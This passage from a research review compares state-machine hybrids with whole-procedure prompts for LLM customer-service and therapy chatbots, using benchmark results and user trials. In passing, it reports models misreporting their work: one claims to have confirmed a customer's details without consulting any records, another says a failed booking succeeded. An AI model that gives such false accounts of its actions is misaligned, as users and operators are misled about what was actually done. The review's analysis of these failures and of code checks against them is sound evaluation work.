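The state machine significantly improved the score in one case and significantly lowered it in two. Dhage traced these mixed effects to the plan the model wrote before starting work. In successful runs, the order of tools, the order of states and the final output were nearly identical with or without the state machine. The plans differed in wording, such as "load_document" versus "Load Document", and one such difference was enough to prevent a match. The gain and the losses are therefore weak evidence of how consistently the models did the work.

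Dhage then made the model submit its plan in a fixed format and blocked all tools until the plan matched the state machine. The last column shows the results. Its only score below 1 came from two runs in which the model failed to call a tool. But the software also began to log a standard version of the plan instead of the model's own wording, so much of the improvement came from the change in logging. Task success was already at least 97% in every case. Compared with the free model, the final version used 15–17% fewer tokens. Qwen took 14–25% less time, while Gemma took 41–47% longer, perhaps because it needed more attempts to write a valid plan.

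Dhage's tasks had no branches and no user, so the models had little chance to take different paths. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found a similar pattern on more varied tasks. Across 1,140 runs by six models without added structure, similarity averaged 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for the values passed to the tools. A state machine fixes the order, which already varied less than the values, but it does not by itself stop the clinic's model from reading "the later one" as 10:40 on one run and 9:20 on the next.

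Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose a more useful definition of when two results count as the same. Designers first list the properties of a result that later steps will use. Two results are "process-equivalent" if they agree on all of those properties, even if they differ in other ways. The model may work in any way between two accepted states, but a result becomes the next official state only if it passes an exit check with conditions set in advance.

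One example is a coding agent that adds a check for invalid bank account numbers. Two runs that produce different code are equivalent if both pass the same tests and make the same changes to interfaces and dependencies. The exit check rejects a run that uses an unapproved library. But if nobody specified whether account numbers may contain lower-case letters, two runs can pass every check even though one produces code that accepts a customer's account number and the other produces code that rejects it.

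Under this definition, most of the uncertainty about the clinic bot's wording no longer counts as inconsistency. "I have two openings" and "two times are free" are equivalent, but a booking at 9:20 still differs from one at 10:40. A curt reply and a kind one would also be equivalent unless the designers listed tone, which is hard to check in code. Mandl and colleagues report no experiment and acknowledge that their approach does not ensure robustness across repeated runs, since an exit check can accept several different results.

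### Repeated conversations with simulated customers

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing hybrid dialogue in *STAGE*. In their system, built at the bank BMO, code determines the next step and the prompt contains only the policy for the current step. They compared this with a prompt containing the whole procedure, using the same model, and ran each case three times. Three of the five workflows (retail, telecoms and card disputes) involved conversations with simulated users.

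The structured system had higher rates of both single-run success and success on all three runs in all 18 combinations of workflow and model. For GPT-5.6 Luna on the telecoms tasks, success on all three runs rose from 32.5% to 92.5%. Part of this increase is automatic, because a system that succeeds more often will also succeed three times in a row more often. The retail result for Gemma 4 26B is better evidence about consistency, because single-run success barely changed, from 78.3% to 80.8%, while success on all three runs rose from 60% to 70%.

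Luo and colleagues then removed one part of the structure at a time. The table gives success on all three runs.

| Workflow and model | Full system | Every step sees the whole policy | Model chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms, GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5% | 70.0% | 45.0% |
| Telecoms, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0% | 64.0% | 84.0% |
| Disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

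Both parts mattered. The narrower prompt helped a great deal, although seeing less of the policy could only hurt an ideal responder. Luo and colleagues suggest that these inexpensive models may not have been able to use the full policy well. The routing test was also harsh, because the model could jump to any step in the graph, including steps that the procedure did not allow next. A hybrid that lets a model choose from a short list of permitted states would probably lose less.

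The longest dispute cases show why adherence should be measured separately from success. With the whole-procedure prompt, the three models reached the correct outcome without a forbidden action in 72–77% of runs, but they never completed every required operation in a valid order. With the structured system, they completed them all in a valid order in 70–91% of runs. The structured system usually cost more to run, up to 14 times as much for Claude Haiku 4.5, though it was cheaper in two combinations. Luo and colleagues did not measure the work of writing the graphs, and nobody rated the replies.

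Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how forcefully code has to intervene to prevent errors. They used generated project conversations in which users asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned finished ones again. The conversations varied and were not repeats of one input. With only the transcript, Qwen3-235B, its step-by-step reasoning switched off, handled 38% of the conversations without error. This rose to 55% with an accurate checklist, 84% with a direct instruction from code at each turn, and 98% when the code also blocked forbidden actions. In one conversation, the model acknowledged that the checklist marked a step as done and then booked it again.

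With reasoning switched on, the difference between instructing and blocking was no longer significant. Blocking can also lower scores. In a separate test, the system had to recognise from free text when an action was due. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model scored lower when the system enforced a model's judgment about this than when it had only the transcript. Enforcement makes the result of a transition check binding, so it helps only to the extent that the check is correct.

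### State machines that govern a character

Rabanser and colleagues point out that taking the same path on every run may not be desirable in open-ended creative work. Two systems from February 2026 apply state machines to such work, using states that stand for a character's mood or attitude.

*Codified Finite-State Machines for Role-Playing* (Peng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read a character's profile, list possible states and write the code that switches between them. After each event in a story, the code sends yes-or-no questions to a smaller model, such as whether others are challenging the character's authority, and uses the answers to choose the next state. That state then helps determine the character's response.

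The first test used simple games with known rules. GPT-4.1 had to name the final state after up to ten events, and its accuracy fell as the sequences grew longer. Reasoning step by step recovered much of the loss, but took about 25 times as much computing time as the state machine. The state machine scored 100% because its rules also defined the correct answers.

The gain was much smaller on 5,141 scenes from six fictional series. GPT-4.1 predicted what a character would do next, and a GPT-4.1 judge compared the prediction with the actual plot. For main characters, the state machine averaged 82.65 out of 100. The best alternative, a running plot summary, averaged 81.70, and the written profile alone averaged 81.10. The state machine helped the weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 more, raising the average for all characters from 57.16 with the written profile to 62.77.

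Peng and colleagues also tested conversations of up to 20 turns, in which GPT-4.1 played roles such as a triage nurse and a customer support agent. With written instructions alone, 88.7% of its turns followed the role's manual. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 92.4%, and adding the current state to the prompt raised it to 95.8%. The coded state machine reached 96.1%. Changing the prompt therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement, although the coded version needed much less extra computation.

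A second version of the system gives each state a probability and can pick different states for the same scene. Varying the state produced good responses in fewer attempts than making the model's wording more random. But Peng and colleagues scored only the best of several responses, so the test did not measure how much the responses differed.

In *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026) built a virtual patient for medical training. Its personality has five states of dominance and five of warmth. GPT-4.1 mini scores each message from the user on both dimensions. Code combines these scores with the patient's default, current and earlier states to set the probability of each possible next state, then draws one at random using those probabilities. GPT-4.1 then writes the reply. The randomness is deliberate, so the same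 user messages can lead to different states.

The system also has a deterministic mode, which always selects the most probable state. Pielage and colleagues write that it greatly improves stability, but give no measurements. Stability would be of limited value if the scores were wrong, because a deterministic machine would repeat many of the errors. On 109 German messages, GPT-4.1 mini exactly matched the median rating of three experts in 7–10% of cases for dominance and 23–29% for warmth, depending on the prompt.

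The virtual patient was hostile at first to the 40 people who talked to it and became warmer when they treated it kindly, as its designers intended. In some longer conversations it returned to its domineering default, which Pielage and colleagues attribute to the random transitions. None of them talked to a version without the state machine, so the study cannot show whether the structure improved consistency or response quality.

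### Why a dialogue is hard to repeat

Repeated-run tests are harder to interpret for a conversation than for a COBOL program, because the program stays the same on every run, while a patient's second message depends on the bot's first reply. If that reply differs between two runs, the rest of the conversation may differ too, and a tester cannot easily separate the bot's inconsistency from the user's. Replaying recorded user messages keeps the input fixed, but this works for only one turn at a time, because the next recorded message may answer a question the bot did not ask on this run. Simulated users can continue the conversation, but they also vary, and they may be too easy to deal with. The ones Li and colleagues used were cooperative and never changed their goal.

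None of these experiments measured run-to-run consistency and response quality on the same replies. Researchers could take a recorded conversation up to a difficult message, such as the question about parking, and generate 20 replies from a hybrid and 20 from a freely prompted model. People could then rate all 40 without knowing which system wrote them. The hybrid's worst reply might be rated higher than the freely prompted model's worst, even if its average rating is lower, so a clinic would need both the worst and average ratings to choose between the systems.

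Consistency across runs also matters more to the clinic than to the patient, who sees only one run. The patient is more likely to notice repetition within that conversation, such as a re-prompt for the same thing in slightly different words. None of these tests counted such repetition.

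## Simulated customers: two tests that disagree

Researchers can use simulated customers to compare two designs over hundreds of whole conversations without recruiting anyone. Two such tests in 2026 compared a hybrid with a whole-procedure prompt and reached opposite conclusions. In January, Balaji and colleagues reported that a state machine made customer-service conversations follow their procedures much more closely. In April, Dennis and colleagues reported that the same model failed more often and wrote worse replies with a state machine than without one.

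An earlier paper, *On the Controllability of Large Language Models for Dialogue Interaction* (Wagner and Ultes, SIGDIAL 2024), used recorded conversations about hotels, trains and similar services instead of simulated customers. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 wrote the system's next reply in two versions of the test. In one, the model received the conversation and a database. In the other, a controller replaced the database with an instruction on what the reply should do and which facts to include. According to a separate classifier, 58% of GPT-3.5's controlled replies did the same thing as the original human reply, compared with 35% of its uncontrolled ones. For Llama 3, the figures were 45% and 23%.

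The controller's instructions came from annotations of the original replies, so they were always right. The test therefore shows that the models could follow correct instructions, but not how a real controller would find them. In one example, the human operator had failed to book a room. The controlled model apologised, while the uncontrolled model said the booking had succeeded, probably because nothing in its prompt recorded the failure.

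### JourneyBench: code chooses the next step

Balaji and colleagues built a test, JourneyBench, from procedures for online shopping, loan applications and telecoms support. A language model drafted ten candidate procedures, five call-centre workers reviewed each one, and the researchers chose three of the four that all five approved. Every possible route through a procedure became a test case. GPT-4o played the customer, and prewritten tool results steered each conversation along its intended route. The researchers made harder variants by withholding information the customer would need or by making a tool return an error. JourneyBench contains 703 conversations and 41 tools.

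The whole-procedure prompt contained the branches as if-then statements and listed all the tools. The state machine gave the model the instructions and tools for one step at a time. After each tool call, code tested the result against written conditions, chose the next step and replaced the prompt and tools. The researchers had a commercial interest in the result because they work at Observe.AI, whose clients use the state-machine design in their call centres.

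The score for a conversation depends only on its tool calls:

score = ΣCᵢ / ΣEᵢ if the model made exactly the expected calls in the expected order, and 0 otherwise

Here Eᵢ is the number of input values that call i should contain, and Cᵢ is the number that the model got right. The overall score is the average over all conversations. Suppose the clinic expects a calendar lookup, a patient-record lookup and a booking, with two values each. A conversation that books the wrong slot scores 5/6, or 0.83, while one that includes a harmless second calendar lookup scores 0. The score is a strict measure of adherence, but it doesn't reflect how much harm an error does or what the replies say.

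Each cell below gives the score with the whole-procedure prompt and then with the state machine.

| Model | Average over domains | Nothing went wrong | A tool failed | Information was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .564 → .717 | .871 → .873 | .511 → .857 | .309 → .530 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .437 → .649 | .720 → .718 | .326 → .816 | .263 → .414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | .253 → .578 | .234 → .504 | .285 → .776 | .240 → .453 |
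| Llama 3.3 | .252 → .330 | .237 → .311 | .264 → .345 | .256 → .332 |

The two GPT models gained from the state machine only when a tool failed or the customer lacked necessary information. Claude 3.5 Haiku more than doubled its score even in conversations without these problems, while Llama 3.3 improved only a little in any of them. GPT-4o-mini with the state machine outscored GPT-4o with the whole procedure in its prompt. All four models date from 2024.

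The size of the overall gain therefore depends on how often something goes wrong in the test, which the researchers chose. If a tool failed in 5% of a company's conversations and information were missing in another 5%, GPT-4o would average about 0.825 with the whole-procedure prompt and 0.855 with the state machine, a gain of 3 points instead of the 15 in the test.

Part of the gain also follows directly from the design. When a tool fails, the expected sequence of calls ends there, because the later calls can no longer work. The state machine withholds the later tools, so the model can't call them. This is a real advantage, and the clinic's state machine has it too. A shorter sequence also leaves fewer chances for error, which may explain why GPT-4o-mini did better in the state machine when a tool failed than when none did.

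A response can score as correct even though most customers would probably prefer the one marked wrong. In one test, the system had failed to verify a telecoms customer, who then asked whether there was an outage downtown. GPT-4o, with the whole-procedure prompt, looked it up and reported that there was. GPT-4o-mini, in the state machine, replied that it had no tool for this. The procedure required verification first, so only the refusal counted as correct. Balaji and colleagues also had a model grade conversations for tone, clarity and whether the agent resolved the request. The average was 84%, but they do not report it separately for the two designs, so JourneyBench provides no evidence about which design gives better responses.

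The simulated customer made mistakes too. It sometimes ended a conversation before finishing its tasks. It also invented information, in one case choosing to pay by credit card when its instructions contained no payment method. Invented details matter most in the conversations with missing information, where the agent should stop, and they may explain some of the low scores there in both designs.

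### LangGraph: a model chooses the next step

Dennis and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on travel booking, Zoom technical support, and insurance claims. The travel and Zoom procedures had 14 steps each, and the insurance procedure had 55. Claude also played the customer, and each design held 200 conversations in each domain. The state machine, built with LangGraph, added the current step's instructions to the prompt. At each branching point, it made an extra call to Claude to read the conversation and choose the next step. Neither design had tools.

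Claude then graded the transcripts from 1 to 5 without knowing which design had produced them. Coherence, which the researchers call consistency, meant that the agent did not contradict itself or repeat questions within a conversation. Each cell gives the whole-procedure prompt's score first, then the state machine's.

| Criterion | Travel | Zoom | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 4.53 / 4.17 | 4.92 / 4.62 | 4.78 / 4.42 |
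| Accuracy about what the user said | 4.64 / 4.21 | 4.92 / 4.75 | 4.79 / 4.45 |
| Coherence | 4.96 / 4.32 | 4.99 / 4.55 | 4.83 / 4.39 |
| Handling of changes and difficulties | 4.96 / 4.62 | 5.00 / 4.52 | 4.96 / 4.38 |
| Naturalness | 5.00 / 4.84 | 5.00 / 4.64 | 5.00 / 4.58 |

The whole-procedure prompt scored significantly higher in all 15 comparisons. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure if Claude rated its task success 3 or lower. Task success measured whether the agent carried the procedure through to one of its endpoints.

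| Per conversation | Travel | Zoom | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 11.5% / 24% | 0.5% / 9% | 5% / 17% |
| Turns | 16.4 / 16.5 | 12.7 / 14.7 | 19.0 / 26.4 |
| Model calls | 8.7 / 10.8 | 6.9 / 9.4 | 10.0 / 17.3 |
| Tokens | 27,687 / 17,645 | 21,429 / 12,517 | 68,132 / 42,876 |
| Cost | $0.103 / $0.077 | $0.076 / $0.054 | $0.223 / $0.174 |

The state machine made more calls, partly because it needed extra ones to choose branches, but it used fewer tokens because it did not send the whole procedure every time. The whole-procedure prompt therefore cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much, a difference of at most about five cents a conversation.

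Language models tend to favour text like their own, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade all 1,200 conversations again. The whole-procedure prompt still scored significantly higher for task success, accuracy and coherence in every domain, but for handling changes and difficulties it kept a significant lead only in travel. The gap in naturalness shrank from as much as 0.4 points to between 0.02 and 0.06. Claude had given the whole-procedure conversations an average of 5.00 for naturalness in all three domains, although it had been told that a 5 should be rare. The evidence that this state machine made conversations less accurate and less coherent is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made them less natural.

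The published failure rates use only Claude's grades, but GPT-4.1's average task-success scores point the same way. Neither grader could check claims about the outside world. In one insurance conversation with the whole-procedure prompt, the model had no records to consult but wrote that it had confirmed the customer's details, and Claude gave the conversation 5 for task success.

### Did the state machine lose information?

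Dennis and colleagues' software stored the conversation history and carried it from step to step, and the instructions at a travel branching point told the model to decide from the conversation so far. The model in the state machine therefore had the customer's words. This counts against part of their explanation for the result, which is that a model that sees one step at a time loses track of what the customer has said. The model did lack the instructions for the other steps, which can matter for the reasons given in the theory section.

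Their examples do not show such a loss either. In one, four friends want to visit Spain and give a budget of €2,600. The state-machine agent took this as the group's total, and the customer objected that it was per person. Dennis and colleagues cite this as information lost between steps, but the customer had not said "per person" before, and the agent corrected itself at once. In the matching conversation with the whole-procedure prompt, the customer never raised the point.

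The Zoom example has a similar flaw. Both agents suggested checking whether the browser had permission to use the microphone. One simulated customer found that it did not, which solved the problem. The other replied that it already did, so the agent in the state machine had to look for another cause. These differences should mostly average out over 200 conversations, so they don't overturn the overall result, but these examples cannot explain it.

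Repeated questions probably have a different cause, the procedure's checklist of required information. The travel procedure required dates or a timeframe before the agent offered any options, and a customer with flexible dates may never supply either. In the conversation about Spain, Claude had this checklist in its whole-procedure prompt, but accepted that the dates were flexible and went on to the options. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation about Japan in which a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, ran inside a state machine for the same procedure. The customer said the dates were flexible, and the agent asked about dates or preferences three times before offering anything. The agent had acknowledged the answer and so had not forgotten it, but the checklist probably led it to treat a reasonable answer as insufficient and ask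 again.

The same paper gives evidence that state machines need not fail more often. The one built around the 3-billion-parameter model failed on 4.5% of travel conversations by the same measure, compared with 24% for LangGraph with Claude and 11.5% for Claude with the whole procedure. Its average task-success score was lower than LangGraph's (3.93 compared with 4.17), so it seldom did very well despite failing less often. Since a far weaker model got through the same flowchart with fewer failures, many of LangGraph's failures probably came from how that particular machine chose its branches.

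### Why the results differ

| | JourneyBench | The LangGraph test |
|---|---|---|
| Transition check | Code, from tool results | An extra call to the model |
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Tools | 41 | None |
| Faults | Failed tools and missing information | None, though some customers were vague or sceptical |
| Measure | Exact tool calls and their values | Grades from a language model |

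The results conflict less than the conclusions suggest, because Dennis and colleagues tested a setting where a state machine could help little and could do harm in several ways. JourneyBench found no benefit for GPT-4o when nothing went wrong. Dennis and colleagues tested a stronger model under roughly those conditions and added a transition check that could be wrong. The insurance procedure has six branching points, so the check's errors can compound as in the p^k calculation.

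Luo and colleagues' structured system also became much less reliable when a model chose the next step. In the LangGraph test, the model could choose only from permitted branches, which should make errors less common but does not eliminate them.

The measures also reward different behaviour. Claude offered travel options without the dates the checklist required, and the grader gave that conversation 5 for task success, though a strict measure of adherence would have given it a lower score. In JourneyBench, the agent that answered the question about the outage lost credit for being helpful in much the same way. Some of the disagreement is therefore about whether an agent should depart from a procedure when the customer would probably want it to.

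Dennis and colleagues accept that state machines may still help weaker models and conversations that use tools, so their evidence supports a narrower claim than their title, which declares such systems obsolete for procedural tasks. A more decisive test would run one strong model on JourneyBench's cases with both kinds of transition check, count the tool calls, and have people rate the replies.

### Tests with newer models

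In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar comparison in June. They tested three designs on 97 simulated banking tasks, using five fairly inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The first design had no added structure, the second added three files of written advice to the prompt, and the third was a state machine in which code moved the conversation through greeting, triage, identity verification, planning, execution and confirmation. A task succeeded only if the model made all the required changes and left the bank's database exactly as it should be.

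The state machine lowered the success rate for four of the five models. The explanation above does not easily account for this, because code made the transitions, the models had tools, and the measure did not depend on a grader. The likely reason is that the machine fit the work poorly. In JourneyBench, each state contained a step of the actual procedure. The bank's procedures were scattered across 698 documents, and the machine used one general sequence of phases for every task. It could restrict the model's tools, but it could not specify which account to close first. It also triggered re-prompts and retries, which made it more expensive than the plain model in almost every condition.

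In all ten combinations of model and search method, the written advice made the values that models entered in the database more accurate, but it did not raise the overall success rate. A typical task needed eight database changes, and all of them had to be correct, so a modest improvement in each could easily have no visible effect on the final score.

The state machine was also supposed to stop the model from changing anything before it had verified the customer. It enforced this only by controlling the phase, so a conversation in the wrong phase could get past the check. Lim and colleagues then attached the same condition to the tools that made the changes. Unauthorised changes fell to zero, and the success rate did not fall. In the clinic, the booking function itself would not run until the record lookup had returned exactly one patient. Such a check is useful even without a state machine.

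Lim and colleagues also found that replacing the model that played the customer could alter the rate of unauthorised changes by a factor of three. JourneyBench used GPT-4o as the customer and the LangGraph test used Claude, so their results would not be directly comparable even if everything else matched.

In October, *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) reported a test with no simulated customer. Four models with downloadable weights carried out written business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods, in 15,475 trials. The models either had the whole procedure in the prompt or received it from a server that released each step only after the model reported completing the previous one. The table gives the results for the whole-procedure prompt first, then for one step at a time.

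| Model | Followed the procedure | Followed it and got the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% |

The smallest model gained the most, as expected if structure compensates for weakness. The other three models' overall share of correct answers fell by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. But a bank should not want some of the answers they lost. In a procedure for vetting business customers, each model gave 31–49% of its correct answers with the whole-procedure prompt without doing any of the required checks.

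The standard for "followed the procedure" was lenient because a model only had to call half the expected tools. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, the step-by-step version did worse for GLM 5 (84%, down from 87%) and Kimi K2.5 (83%, down from 89%). The step instructions also contained some guidance that the whole-procedure prompt lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving the procedure one step at a time.

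Results varied widely between procedures. Releasing one step at a time raised the share of trials that were both correct and compliant by 40 points for detecting fake traffic, but lowered it by 22 points for classifying videos, which has many branches. Unlike JourneyBench's code, the server did not choose branches from tool results, so these losses mainly reflect the effect of hiding later steps. An early version of a customer-service procedure listed the conditions for escalating a case before the conditions for resolving it. Models that received one step at a time followed this flawed order more closely than models that saw the whole procedure, so they escalated cases they should have resolved and scored 14 points lower. Reordering the conditions cut the gap to 4 points.

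General ability may also be a poor guide to which models need structure. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested a planning model that directed several specialist models, on data analysis rather than conversation. Without this structure, GPT-5.5 and a Gemini model had similar accuracy, 21% and 25%. The structure raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 35 points because that model often answered without looking anything up. Gemini already looked things up and gained less than one point. The structure lowered accuracy by about 5 points for models that investigated carefully on their own. If conversation works the same way, a developer should first check how often a model skips steps.

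None of these tests used the strongest models available in late 2026. The trend suggests that a state machine would improve their adherence less in ordinary conversations, but it is weak evidence of how they would behave when tools fail.

### Checking conditions without fixing the order

A developer can also enforce the conditions for each action and let the model choose the order. *FLOWAGENT* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) does this with a language for listing what must happen before each tool call or final answer. In its hospital example, the model can't look for appointments until it has checked the hospital and department, but a user can switch hospitals at any time and the model checks again. Code first warns the model about actions that are not yet available, then rejects any that it proposes anyway. If a user demands the result of a booking that has not happened, the code stops the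 model from announcing one. This addresses the false confirmation that the clinic's state machine could not prevent, provided the software can recognise a message as a confirmation.

The researchers tested the system with simulated users who followed the expected order and with others who changed their requests, skipped steps or avoided questions. Each cell shows two success rates for GPT-4o, first with the best of three prompts containing the whole procedure and then with FlowAgent.

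| Test set | Ordinary requests | With unexpected requests |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 62.5% / 67.7% | 18.2% / 32.0% |
| STAR | 40.2% / 42.8% | 5.2% / 10.2% |
| SGD | 34.6% / 32.8% | 4.0% / 7.2% |

FlowAgent helped most when users behaved unexpectedly, but it still failed in most of those conversations. Shi and colleagues describe its drop in performance with such users as slight. That description fits partial progress on their own test set, which fell from 85% to 75%, but not the share of users who achieved their main goal, which fell by more than half. They also compared the system only with prompts, so the results cannot show that it is more flexible than a state machine.

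In a separate test with unexpected requests, they switched off the two kinds of control in turn. On their own test set, success fell from 57.3% to 55.7% without the blocking, and to 43.8% with neither control. On SGD, removing the blocking alone halved success, from 16.7% to 8.3%. Warnings may therefore account for much of the gain in success in some tasks, though only the blocking provides a guarantee.

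### Training the procedure into the model

A developer whose main objection to a whole-procedure prompt is its cost can train the procedure into a small model instead. In the study that included the small Qwen state machine, Dennis and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write thousands of conversations that followed different routes through the travel, Zoom and insurance flowcharts. They then trained models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on these conversations. The trained models ran conversations with only a one-line prompt and no state machine.

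On the travel task, the trained 3-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on all five criteria than the same model inside a state machine, and four of the differences were statistically significant. The trained 8-billion-parameter models reached 87–98% of the scores Claude achieved with a whole-procedure prompt, but they failed more often. They failed on 11% of Zoom conversations, compared with 0.5% for Claude, and on 9% of insurance conversations, compared with 5%. On Zoom, the trained model lagged most in accuracy, perhaps because a small model contains less information about the product.

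Dennis and colleagues calculate that a conversation costs 128 to 462 times less than with Claude and the whole-procedure prompt, and that training costs another $50 to $80. They assume that the developer keeps a rented processor busy with many conversations at once. At their price of $2.50 an hour, the processor costs $60 a day even when idle, as much as about 270 insurance conversations with Claude. A call centre could therefore save a great deal, but a single clinic might pay more than it would with Claude.

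Changing the procedure requires retraining the model, which takes 30 to 50 minutes on eight high-end processors or 3 to 4 hours on one. Training also gives up most of the guarantees a state machine can provide. No separate component chooses the branches, which removes one source of error, but the model can still skip a step and no code will stop it. A clinician or auditor also can't read the procedure from the model's weights.

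Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation*, trained a model, kept a flowchart in its prompt, and tested it on real people. They drew flowcharts from more than 30,000 service conversations at four banks in China, had GPT-4 write 1,800 example conversations from the flowcharts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the examples. Over three months, their system and three commercial ones each made 125 contacts with customers about their ability to repay debts. The commercial systems were a decision tree, a scripted chat flow and a system of language-model agents built with the toolkit Dify. Human experts judged that the trained model achieved its goal most often and handled conversation most flexibly. They rated the traditional systems highly only for speed and accuracy.

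The researchers had built the winning system themselves. Each system had 125 contacts, so moderate differences could be due to chance. The systems also differed in model, training and control method, so the comparison does not isolate the flowchart's contribution.

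## Experiments with people: structured systems against a freely prompted model

Only people can report how natural a conversation felt to them, and language models are an unreliable substitute. In the LangGraph test, for example, Dennis and colleagues found a gap in naturalness with Claude as the grader, but it almost disappeared with GPT-4.1. Experiments with people are rarer and usually much smaller than simulations. Only one of the three most relevant experiments included a state machine enforced by code.

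### A therapy chatbot with twelve states

Elahimanesh and colleagues ran that experiment with a chatbot for the Self-Attachment Technique, a self-administered therapy in which adults imagine forming a caring bond with themselves as children. They randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to use one of three versions for eight days, without telling them which one they had. All three versions used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the same web page. Participants were on average 27 years old, and 94% had a university degree.

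The structured version has 12 states in four phases.

| Phase | States | What moves the conversation on |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Greeting, emotion, emotion decider | A model judges whether the user has said enough, and another call classifies the mood |
| Exploration | Event, open conversation | A minimum number of messages in each state, then a move towards an exercise |
| Exercise | Offer, suggestion, explanation, feedback, another exercise | Mostly the user's yes or no |
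| Close | Thanks, end | The session finishes and the system saves a summary |

Suppose a user writes only "sad". The code keeps the dialogue in the emotion state, which requires at least two messages, and the model asks about the feeling. After the second message, a separate model call checks whether she has expressed enough emotion and given enough information to continue. If her mood is positive, the chatbot offers an exercise right away. If it is negative, the chatbot first asks what happened, again for at least two messages. A user who wants to talk longer enters an open conversation of at least four messages before the chatbot steers her back towards an exercise.

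The minimums prevent the model from rushing a terse user into an exercise, but someone who explains everything in one message still has to answer another question. Elahimanesh and colleagues do not report how often the model's judgment was wrong or how closely the conversations in any version followed the stages of the therapy, so the trial is evidence about response quality but not predictability.

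The second version combined the same instructions into one prompt covering the whole procedure, with no code to track the stages. The third was GPT-4o with a short prompt and no information about the therapy, which controlled for the effect of having a chatbot to talk to. Participants rated their version from 1 to 5 at the end. Higher ratings are better on every measure except off-topic replies.

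| Rating | State machine | Whole-procedure prompt | Plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 3.96 | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Empathy | 3.73 | 3.44 | 3.90 |
| Trust | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Memory of past conversations | 3.68 | 3.35 | 3.26 |
| Satisfaction | 3.64 | 3.35 | 3.47 |
| Off-topic replies | 1.73 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Ease of use | 4.00 | 3.83 | 3.79 |

Only the difference in naturalness was statistically significant (p = 0.0018), and it would remain significant after correcting for seven tests. The state machine scored 0.91 points higher than the whole-procedure prompt. The published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.4 points, so the true difference could be modest or very large.

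The other six results are harder to interpret. With about 22 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions only if the difference was at least about 0.85 standard deviations, or roughly three-quarters of a point if the other ratings varied as much as naturalness did. The plain model's small lead in empathy could be chance or a real advantage that the trial was too small to confirm. Empathy and trust were also each rated with a single question, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's mental health improved.

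### Shorter messages, and more of them

The structured version may have felt more natural partly because it sent less text, in shorter messages. In the chat logs, it sent each person about 21 messages over the eight days, averaging 230 characters. The whole-procedure prompt sent about 15 messages averaging 409 characters, and the plain model about 10 averaging 635. The totals per person were about 4,800, 6,000 and 6,200 characters respectively. People using the structured version also wrote shorter messages, averaging 29 characters compared with 39 and 43.

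Elahimanesh and colleagues argue that this rhythm is closer to human conversation and that long messages read like a lecture. The rhythm may well have helped, but length alone does not explain the ratings, because the whole-procedure prompt produced much shorter messages than the plain model and did not score higher for naturalness. A developer can also get short messages without a state machine, since the base prompt for the humility dialogue specified 20 to 40 words. Running the whole-procedure prompt with a limit of about 230 characters would show how much of the structured version's lead remains.

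The larger number of messages may not reflect greater interest either, because the machine requires several messages in some states. A full session that explores a painful event takes the user roughly ten messages, so twenty-one replies in eight days amount to about two such sessions. The typical rating therefore reflects an early impression.

### What else the structured version had

The first two versions differed in memory as well as in the state machine. The structured version wrote a summary of the user's emotions, preferences and personal circumstances after every three messages, and kept these summaries from one session to the next. The version with the whole-procedure prompt had no such long-term memory.

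The two versions also chose differently from the same 27 exercises. The whole-procedure prompt followed a fixed schedule. In the structured version, code removed the exercises that did not suit the day and stage of the programme, then a model picked the one that best fitted the user's current mood and history and rewrote it for that person. Someone who had mentioned an argument with a sister might get an exercise adapted to it, which could easily make the whole conversation feel more natural.

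Elahimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the state machine from that of the memory. They explain that the model calls for different stages need a shared memory to pass information to one another. But many hybrids pass along the transcript instead, and the researchers could have given the whole-procedure prompt the same summaries and the same method of choosing exercises. That comparison would have isolated the state machine's effect much better.

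The memory ratings are only weak evidence about whether memory caused the lead in naturalness. People rated the structured version 0.33 points higher on memory than the whole-procedure prompt, but the difference was not significant. One might expect a clearer difference if memory were the cause, though people may notice that a conversation flows well without recognizing memory as the reason.

The paper's conclusion that holding the content constant isolated the effects of structure is too strong, because the systems also differed in memory and exercises. The trial shows that a system with a state machine can feel more natural than the same instructions in one prompt, even though it holds users in some states for a minimum number of messages. Because of the other differences, we can't tell from the trial whether adding a state machine to an otherwise identical system would have this effect.

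### An expert's script without a state machine

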